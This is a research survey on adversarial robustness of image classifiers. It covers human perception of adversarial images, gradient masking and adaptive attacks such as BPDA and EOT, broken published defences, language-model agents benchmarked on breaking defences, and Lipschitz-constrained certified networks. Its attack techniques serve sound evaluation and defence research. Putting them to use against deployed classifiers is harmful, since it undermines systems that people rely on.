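Adversarial examples can fool people who see them very briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. They designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, eight times the usual one for ImageNet.

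The viewers chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Of the 35 people who saw pets, 29 were less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The perturbations might only have made the images harder to see, so the team also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down, which are just as strong but no longer fit the image. Twenty-two of the 35 people did worse with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. In another test, neither available answer was correct, and perturbations with a budget of 40/255 still biased people towards the class they were designed to suggest.

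The perturbations generally didn't fool people who had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback connections in the brain may make people more robust when there is time for them to work. Or people may still be vulnerable to other perturbations, which attacks on networks without feedback don't produce.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found much larger effects with perturbations designed on adversarially trained networks. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.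 Perturbations of the same size designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

An ℓ2 budget of 30 is much less than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people from recognising objects. But it is about five times the largest perturbation the standard ImageNet benchmark allows. These images have 150,528 values, and changing every one by the full ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

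*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports that perturbations designed for networks influence people. But the results of such experiments can depend on their design. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that people often matched a network's label by making educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, and from the short list of answers on offer. When the researchers controlled for this, agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance.

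The robustness researcher Stanislav Fort thinks that people don't have this weakness in general, and that no small change would make a person see a cat as a rocket, even if the attacker had the same access to the person's brain as attackers have to a network. The results of Gaziv and colleagues don't refute this, because their perturbations were large by benchmark standards and every category was an animal. Fort's view is harder to defend for CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of at most 8/255 made people noticeably worse at naming what was in a picture, though they still got most of the images right.

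Nobody can compute the gradients of a human brain, so researchers have to test people with perturbations made for neural networks. Any that fool people show a vulnerability, but a better attack might still exist if these perturbations fail.

### Excessive invariance

Robust accuracy can count a wrong answer as correct when a perturbation changes what people see. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog until everyone sees a cat, a network that still answers "dog" counts as robust, although its answer is now wrong. This failure, in which a model keeps its answer although the true class has changed, is called excessive invariance. A network that calls every picture a cat is the extreme case. No attack can change its answer, so its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the same as its clean accuracy, 10%.

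The problem comes from the definition of robustness. Let c(x) be the true class of an image x. Robust accuracy requires that

f(x + δ) = c(x) for every permitted change δ,

whereas Zhang and Evans use a definition that requires

f(x + δ) = c(x + δ).

The two criteria are equivalent as long as no permitted change alters the true class. If a permitted change does alter it, no network can satisfy both. At the perturbation budget that Gaziv and colleagues used, a network that always kept its original answer would disagree with about 90% of human answers on their attacked images.

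AutoAttack can't detect excessive invariance, because it searches only for changes that alter the network's answer. To detect it, researchers would have to search for changes that alter a person's answer but not the network's, and then show people the results. Bartoldson and colleagues showed their labellers only images that the network got wrong, so their study doesn't measure how often excessive invariance occurs among the 7,371 it got right.

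Perfect robustness is also hard to define at large perturbation budgets. Elsayed and colleagues could say that people who saw an image briefly were mistaken, because people with unlimited time still saw the original class. If a perturbation changes the answers of people with unlimited time, it isn't clear whether it has fooled them or changed what the picture shows.

### Perceptual manifolds

Another way to compare networks with people is to look at everything a network accepts as an example of a class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For a class c, it is

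{x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9},

which contains every possible image that the network assigns to c with more than 90% confidence. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. To collect samples from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and take gradient steps that raise the log-probability of class c until the network's confidence passes 90%. The procedure works like PGD without a perturbation budget: the only limit is that values stay between 0 and 1.

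They then estimate the set's dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the samples vary. One measure is the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its values for networks are lower bounds.

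| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The paper's main comparison, 3,060 dimensions for a network against about 20 for natural images, uses one measure for the network and the other for the images, but the gap is very large on either measure. The standard network's samples look like noise to a person.

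Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the set of images that a network calls "cat" extends in almost every direction, it will pass close to any picture of a dog, and a small change to that picture will be enough to make the network call it "cat". They illustrate the idea with a random point and a randomly placed ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions. The expected squared distance between them is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 if it has all 3,072, compared with 512 between two random points.

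The theory implies that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds. This held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to 73.71%. The manifolds of the more robust networks were also further from random images. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, people could recognise some samples for horse, dog and deer, and those classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable. The trend also held on ImageNet among networks with at least 70% clean accuracy, a cutoff meant to keep large differences in clean accuracy from distorting the result.

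The correlation doesn't show that lowering the manifold's dimension makes a network robust. Apart from the standard network, all 18 owe their robustness to adversarial training, which might lower the dimension as a side effect. A more convincing test would lower the dimension without adversarial training, for example through the architecture, and check whether the network becomes robust.

The sampling method also makes some correlation almost inevitable. Every sample begins as noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the noise. The dimension is therefore partly another measure of how easily the network's answer changes.

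The comparison with people is also uneven, because people would call more images cats than just natural photographs of cats. They also recognise drawings of cats, and photographs of cats with a little noise added in any direction. But they surely wouldn't see cats in the images of pure noise that a standard network classifies as cats.

### Are more human-like networks more robust?

If robustness depends on seeing as people do, networks that resemble human vision in other ways might also be harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this on 144 ImageNet models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They took scores from 105 benchmarks in Brain-Score, a library of tests that compare models with biological vision. Some compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex, some compare its behaviour with people's, and others measure its accuracy on tasks such as recognising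 distorted images. They then attacked the models with AutoAttack at budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

Average scores said little about robustness. The table gives the percentage of the variation in robust accuracy that each average explains.

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to neural recordings | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
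| Accuracy on visual tasks | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. More robust models tended to respond to textures more as the visual cortex does, and to classify objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. With 105 benchmarks and three budgets, a few fairly strong correlations could arise by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation because several of the best predictors concern texture and shape. The collection also includes adversarially trained models, so a shared cause is possible here too. Hoak and colleagues kept the budgets small, with the largest a quarter of the ImageNet standard, so that the models' scores would stay spread out. Stronger attacks would have reduced many of the scores to zero.

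The study provides less evidence about architecture than its size suggests, because Hoak and colleagues had to exclude all seven VOne models, whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex. These models altered or masked the gradients that AutoAttack needs, so the attack couldn't run on them properly. The team suspects that earlier researchers overestimated the models' robustness for the same reason.

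## How a network can appear robust when it is not

The VOne models that Hoak and colleagues had to exclude are an example of gradient masking, a problem that has misled researchers for years. PGD and most of the attacks in AutoAttack follow the gradient of the loss. If that gradient is useless, the attack can fail even when an adversarial example lies well within the budget, and the network's measured robust accuracy comes out too high.

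### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an "image" is a single number x, which starts at 0.02, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. Let M be the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. The network makes an error when M is negative. A smooth network might have

M(x) = 0.5 − x.

The slope is −1 everywhere, so PGD moves x to the right and finds an error as soon as x passes 0.5.

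Now make the margin jagged:

M(x) = 0.5 − x + 2r,

where r is what remains after rounding x down to a multiple of 0.1. The graph becomes a row of short ramps. Along each ramp the slope is −1 + 2 = +1, and at the end of each ramp the margin drops suddenly by 0.2. PGD uses only the slope, so it moves x to the left and finishes at −1, where the margin is 1.5, up from 0.52 at the start. The network appears robust at this image, yet it misclassifies every x from 0.6 upwards, a fifth of the permitted range.

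Random guessing would find an error after about five tries. The attacker could also measure the slope over a longer distance. The margin falls from 1.02 at x = −0.48 to 0.02 at x = 0.52, a slope of −1, so the attacker would correctly move right. Averaging the local slopes wouldn't help, because every one of them is +1. The margin falls only at the jumps, which the gradient leaves out.

The robustness researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a similar case in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, involving a defence published at a leading computer security conference. The network had 92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its developers' attack raised that to 100% on the images tested. Carlini changed one character of the code so that the attack lowered the loss instead of raising it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

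### Causes and remedies

Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a way around this called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forwards, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if the rounding were a smooth function. Rounding changes each value only slightly, so g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1, is a close enough substitute. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, and the attack may need more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real rounding step. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both directions,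 the attack failed completely on one defence and was many times weaker on another.

Randomness causes a different difficulty. A defence might resize each image by a random amount, or switch off random units in the network. A gradient computed from one run is then specific to that run's random choices, and the next prediction will use others. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n random draws r₁, …, rₙ:

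∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x).

With 100 draws, the noise in the estimate is a tenth of what it would be with one.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, for example in a loop that cleans up the image before classification. Athalye and colleagues search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, so they don't have to differentiate through it.

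Even an ordinary network with no defence can mask its gradients if it is too confident. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = p · (∇ₓz_wrong − ∇ₓz_correct),

where z stands for a class score and p is the probability the network gives to the wrong class. If the correct class leads by 110, p is about 10⁻⁴⁸. Standard single-precision arithmetic can't store a positive number that small, so the computer rounds p to zero and the whole gradient with it. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, ran into this with networks trained to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. PGD and similar attacks failed to fool three convolutional networks completely even with unlimited perturbations. The team fixed the problem by attacking the difference between the two scores, which has no factor p in its gradient.

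Changing the attack's loss also defeats defences that train the network in an unusual way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained to place its output near a fixed target point for each class. Attacks using the usual cross-entropy loss did poorly. When they attacked the distances to the target points directly, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5%.

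Two other remedies work without the defended network's gradient. The attacker can build a simplified copy without the troublesome component, make adversarial examples for the copy, and try them on the original. This works well only if the copy behaves almost identically to the original, and networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights can differ too much. The attacker can also use a gradient-free search such as Square Attack, which takes many more queries but can work where derivatives are useless.

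An attack designed around a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack. Designing one often takes more than choosing a remedy from a list. For example, Tramèr and colleagues studied a detector that rejects images whose class scores shift unusually when it adds random noise. Its developers had attacked it using PGD with EOT, with little success, because PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong answer, which the detector flags. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a clean image of another class and looked for a perturbation that reproduced that image's scores. Combined with EOT, this attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector, which had a previously reported detection rate of 71.4%, caught none of the attacked images.

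### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- Black-box attacks, which have no access to the weights, beat white-box attacks, which do.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still leaves the network with some accuracy.

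The unlimited-budget check is especially useful because the highest possible accuracy can be calculated in advance. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every CIFAR-10 image into the same uniform grey square. A network that gives that square one label is right for only 10% of the images, so its true robust accuracy at this budget can't be higher than 10%. One defence, an ensemble inspired by error-correcting codes, was reported to have nearly 40%. Tramèr and colleagues removed some operations that made its gradients numerically unstable, and their attack then reduced its accuracy to 5% at a budget of just 0.031, or about 8/255.

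Evaluators can also test the attack. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the perturbation budget, leave the rest of the defence in place, and run the same attack. If the attack doesn't find an adversarial example, its failure against the original network is little evidence of robustness.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a network is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had started to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although some defences mask gradients without showing these signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case.

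### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activation is a clear example of gradient masking built into the architecture, because its designers masked the gradients on purpose. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces ReLU throughout a network with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. In the paper's most robust setting, each layer keeps a tenth of its values. The rest of the network and its training can stay the same.

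A layer with two units and k = 1 keeps the larger value and sets the other to zero. Suppose the next layer subtracts the second value from the first. If the units have values 3.00 and 2.90, the result is 3.00 − 0 = 3.00. If a small perturbation changes the values to 2.94 and 2.96, the result becomes 0 − 2.96 = −2.96. With ReLU, the same perturbation would change the result only from 0.10 to −0.02.

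In a full network, a switch in an early layer can cause more switches in later ones. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a randomly initialised layer, the perturbation needed to change the set of winners shrinks as the layer gets wider. Almost any small step therefore crosses a jump, and the gradient on one side gives little information about the network's behaviour on the other. They also argue that BPDA would fail, because an attacker would have to approximate the activation in every layer and the errors would build up.

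Such a network can still be trained with gradients, because training changes the weights rather than the image and adds up the loss over many images. In a wide layer, different images tend to have different winners, so a small change in the weights makes the loss jump for only a few images at a time, and the total loss changes fairly smoothly.

Xiao and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, using PGD and several other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked the k-WTA networks that Xiao's team had released. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

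| Training and activation | Clean | Lowest under the original attacks | Under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ReLU | 92.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Standard, k-WTA | 89.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5 | 43.6 | not tested |
| Adversarial, k-WTA | 78.9 | 50.7 | 0.16 |

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 20 to 40 in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated without reliably getting worse for the network, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the margin around clean images. It stayed roughly constant over tiny distances and then jumped to a new level, even when the perturbation changed the image by no more than 0.1%.

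The attack therefore measured the slope over longer distances. At each step, it estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image, the network classified almost no images correctly. Averaging over perturbations helps the attacker in roughly the same way that adding up the loss over many images helps training. It also made BPDA unnecessary, because the attacker did not have to approximate any single layer.

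Xiao and colleagues had checked for masking. They knew that masked gradients often make black-box attacks stronger than white-box ones, and they found that the black-box attacks were weaker. But their black-box tests used only transferred examples, which are made on another network and are often weak. The network with standard training kept 62.6% accuracy on these examples, far more than it kept under PGD. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the transfer test as weak, and notes that Xiao and colleagues didn't consider a black-box attacker who could query the network.

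The network that scored 0.16% had adversarial training, yet its ReLU counterpart scored 43.6%. Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds real adversarial examples. Here the jumps interfered with that attack too, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

k-WTA counts as an architectural constraint under the random-weights test because its jumps come from the activation function, not from a training penalty. But it doesn't limit how much a small perturbation can change the scores, and because of the jumps, the network doesn't even have a finite Lipschitz constant.

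### The surveys of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defences whose developers argued, without a proof, that they were robust against an attacker with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, reducing the accuracy of four to 0%.

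The remaining two used forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Its accuracy on RobustBench is now 44.04%, so years of stronger attacks have lowered it by only about three percentage points.

After 2018, researchers took adaptive attacks more seriously. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which already had an adaptive evaluation. The team still broke all thirteen using existing techniques, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of a comparable network without the defence. The defences' developers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own, and some had added so many terms to the attack's loss that it became hard to optimise. The team's attacks were usually simpler than the ones the developers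 had tried.

In later cases, masking also inflated early results for the multi-resolution self-ensemble, which combines predictions at several image sizes, and for some networks based on differential equations. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that progress has been slow even on small perturbations and that poor evaluation has often hindered it.

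### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack has made careless evaluation less common. Croce and Hein first used it to retest more than 50 defended models, according to *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the field with its own testing software. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the model's developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and better ones exist for many networks. Talluri describes Margin Decomposition, an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It deals with a form of masking in which the loss has two parts, such as the correct class's score and the highest other score, and the gradient of one part dominates the gradient of the other. Adversarial training can also cause masking. With some batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights, TRADES produces networks that look more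 robust than they are.

Talluri also covers diffusion purification, in which a diffusion model removes a perturbation by adding noise to the image and then reconstructing it. Early evaluators computed the gradients through this process incorrectly and tested too few random draws. Correcting both errors sharply reduced the method's apparent robustness, even in versions that take a majority vote over several reconstructions.

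AI agents have begun to do some of this work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models can break published defences on their own. They searched more than 600,000 papers and narrowed these down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could run the code from only 46 papers, mostly because the other code depended on outdated or undocumented software. This gave them 51 implementations, and they added 24 defences rewritten as clear teaching exercises.

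An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to perturb the images within a standard limit. It succeeds if it cuts the network's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unperturbed images. In the March 2025 version, the best single model broke 21% of the real implementations. By July, Carlini and colleagues reported 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for a combination of agents. The same combination broke 87% of the teaching exercises.

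The other 63% of the real implementations are not necessarily robust. In the March tests, the agents broke none of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. They also never found the right fix when a defence masked its gradients, so that the gradients looked usable but pointed in unhelpful directions.

These scores are also more than a year old, and AI agents have improved a lot since. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents invented language-model attacks that outperform more than 30 existing methods, and argues that any new defence should, at a minimum, be tested with this kind of automated research. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. That now looks too pessimistic, although no published score shows agents matching the best human attackers on image defences.

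### Does the record predict the next failure?

Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. A simple argument from this record is that any new defence will fail too, because others like it always have. Athalye and colleagues explain the failures by noting that an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

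The two surveys allow a rough estimate of how strong the argument is. They cover twenty defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues broke at least partly, seven from 2018 and thirteen from 2020. If a new defence were a random draw from the same pool, Laplace's rule of succession would give it a chance of (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 4.5%, of holding up. (The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that an unbroken run never implies certainty.)

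This estimate is probably somewhat too harsh, because people who break defences tend to pick ones that look breakable and rarely publish their failures. These biases affect the 2018 survey less, since it included every eligible defence from one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, but they made the choice before attacking any of them and reported every result.

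The idea behind a failed defence may still have merit, and Tramèr and colleagues say explicitly that some versions of these techniques may improve robustness. But the record justifies distrust of a high robust accuracy that only the defence's own developers have measured. That distrust should shrink as independent researchers try adaptive attacks and fail, because evidence about a particular network is more informative than how other networks have fared on average.

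Adversarial training is one exception to this record of broken defenses. It is not designed to hide the gradient, and independent attackers have lowered its best-known result only slightly. The gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is a less certain exception because attackers have not tested it for as many years.

Defences with a proof are the other exception. A certificate covers every perturbation within its budget, including those that no existing attack can find, so past failures of unproved defences are almost no evidence against it. RobustBench similarly exempts methods with provable guarantees from its restrictions on defences that hamper gradient attacks. A proof can still be wrong if the software that checks it has errors, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs. A certificate also covers only the specified norm and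 budget. The most direct way to get such a proof for an architectural defence is to limit the Lipschitz constant of each layer.

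## Layers that limit how far a small input change can spread

Adversarial examples exist because a network's layers can increase the distance between two inputs. Two images that differ only by a faint pattern can therefore get very different class scores. If no layer could increase distances, a small change to the image could cause only a small change in the scores, and we could calculate from the scores how much the image can change without changing the predicted class.

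### Why designers aim for a constant of 1

Formally, the Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. When lengths are ℓ2 lengths, the constant of a layer that multiplies by a matrix W is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂. ReLU has a constant of 1, because replacing negative values with zero never moves two numbers further apart.

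These constants multiply from layer to layer, so most designers keep each one at or below 1. The product then also stays at or below 1, however deep the network is.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound on the network's constant, and it can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. Tighter bounds than the product exist, but the computation required by the standard method grows with the cube of the number of units. It is easier to design layers for which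 the product is a good estimate.

### The margin certificate

Suppose a network with an ℓ2 constant of 1 gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "dog" a score of 1.4, and every other class less. The margin is 0.6. The attacker has to close that gap, and the shortest way is to lower the cat score by 0.3 and raise the dog score by 0.3. The list of scores then moves a distance of

√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.424.

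Since the network can't stretch distances, the image has to move at least as far. No change with an ℓ2 length below 0.424 can alter the answer. For a margin M and a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the certified radius is

R = M/(√2 L).

The radius in this example is just above 108/255 (0.4235), the largest of the three budgets at which researchers usually compare these networks on CIFAR-10. The other two are 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282).

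Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't make a network more robust, because M and L both grow tenfold. A large margin therefore doesn't show robustness unless L is also known. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but a change to the image of size about 0.07 is enough to reduce that margin to zero. On the same photograph, a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only about 0.34.

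Computing a Lipschitz certificate takes one pass through the network, while randomised smoothing takes thousands. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) found the Lipschitz certificate about 600 times faster than smoothing for networks that label every pixel of a street scene.

The certificate is also pessimistic. It is calculated for an attacker who can push the scores in the most damaging direction at the greatest possible rate, which the network allows for few images. It guarantees only that the answer is stable. A confidently wrong answer gets a certificate too, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network also classifies correctly.

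### Building layers that cannot stretch

Spectral normalisation, the simplest method, divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm. A matrix that stretches three perpendicular directions by factors of 2, 1 and 0.2 ends up with factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The largest factor no longer amplifies a change, but the others have shrunk too, and a signal scaled by 0.5 in ten successive layers would fall to about a thousandth of its size.

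An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its factors are 1. The difficulty is keeping a matrix orthogonal while training adjusts its entries. The Cayley transform does so with a formula. The layer stores an unrestricted square matrix θ, computes A = θ − θᵀ, and then uses

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

W preserves length because it maps (I + A)x to (I − A)x, and these two vectors have the same length. Subtracting the transpose makes xᵀAx = 0 for every vector x, so both have a squared length of ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖². In two dimensions, A has one free parameter, a, and W is a rotation by an angle of 2 arctan a.

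Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use reflections instead. Their block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer stores a tall matrix V with n columns and computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ picks out the part of the input that lies in the span of V's n columns. Subtracting that part twice reverses its sign and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. With one column, this is the same kind of reflection that Johnson and Rim used to describe ReLU. If V were square, the layer would flip the sign of the whole input, so V must have fewer columns than rows. A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, but the inverse it needs is small and quick to compute.

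Convolutions need another step, because making each filter orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. Cayley and BRO layers first apply a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the edges of the image into a separate small matrix multiplication at each frequency. They make each of those matrices orthogonal and transform the result back.

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), which Prach and Lampert proposed in 2022, replace the exact formula with a cheap rescaling. For each column of θ, the layer adds up the absolute dot products between that column and every column, itself included, and divides the column by the square root of the total. Take two columns of length 1 with a dot product of 0.5. Each total is 1.5. Before rescaling, the matrix can stretch a vector by √1.5, or about 1.22, and afterwards by exactly 1. The other direction shrinks to 0.58. Perpendicular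 columns would lose nothing, and these layers tend to end up nearly orthogonal after training. Araujo and colleagues use a similar rescaling in their SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), which have the form

x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b),

where D is the diagonal matrix of rescaling factors. Here the activation function is part of the layer that has the guarantee.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps its weight matrices orthogonal without such formulas. The matrices start out orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by a small rotation, so they stay orthogonal. Computing the exact rotation takes a lot of computation, but the steps are small enough that the first few terms of a series approximate it well. Once per epoch, the training procedure replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove accumulated error.

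LipNeXt also has no ordinary convolutions. The LipNeXt paper proves that a convolution acting on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the channel. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, dividing them among the four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

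The choice among the many proposed constructions seems to make only a small difference. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the same overall design, with the same data and loss, though memory limits forced some versions to have fewer layers. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 85.4% to 87.2%, and certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%.

Some Lipschitz networks fail the random-weights test. LiResNet, an earlier network from the group behind LipNeXt, uses unrestricted convolutions, and its training loss includes a soft penalty on large estimates of their Lipschitz constants. BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, treats its first layer the same way, or its first seven layers on ImageNet. A network trained like this still has a valid certificate if the certificate divides by the network's actual Lipschitz constant after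 training. LipNeXt's weights satisfy a hard constraint, but the training procedure enforces it, so random unrestricted weights would violate it.

### Sorting instead of ReLU

ReLU never stretches a distance, but it often shrinks one. For example, it turns the pair (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. The gradient also shrinks on its way back through the network, because nothing passes through a unit that is switched off. If each ReLU layer removed half of the gradient's squared length, ten layers would leave about a thirtieth of its length. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but a network whose layers can't stretch distances cannot, so its early layers would learn slowly and its scores would change less than the Lipschitz constant allows.

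The usual replacement, MaxMin, takes the values in pairs and outputs the larger one first. The pair (−4, 3) becomes (3, −4). Only the order changes, so the length stays at 5 and the gradient passes back in full. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) introduced GroupSort, which does the same with larger groups. In the paper's MNIST experiments, Lipschitz networks with MaxMin had higher clean accuracy and larger margins than those with ReLU, and were more robust as a result.

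LipNeXt uses an even simpler activation, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of the values in each layer and leaves the rest unchanged. Taking the absolute value of half of them would be equivalent to MaxMin after a rotation, because the larger of a and b equals (a + b + |a − b|)/2. The three-quarters version raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from MaxMin's 84.4% to 85.0%, so the difference between activations of this type is small.

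### What the training loss contributes

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 still has little certified robustness if its margins are tiny. Training has to enlarge them, and ordinary cross-entropy is poorly suited to this. With ten classes, a logit 0.6 above nine equal rivals gives the correct class a probability of only 17%. An image with that margin already has a certified radius of 0.42, but its loss is still high, so training keeps trying to increase its margin at the expense of images nearer the decision boundary.

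Most teams modify the loss in one of two ways. Prach and Lampert subtract an offset m from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, and divide all the scores by a temperature t. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a typical offset is √2ε, the margin needed for a certified radius of ε, which is 0.6 when ε is 108/255. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. Others raise the scores of the wrong classes by as much as an attacker could with a chosen perturbation size. GloRo does this with an extra "not certified" class, and EMMA, the loss behind LiResNet and LipNeXt, adjusts each wrong class separately. Like adversarial training, these losses penalise the worst case within a given perturbation size, but they derive it from the Lipschitz bound instead of constructing attacked images.

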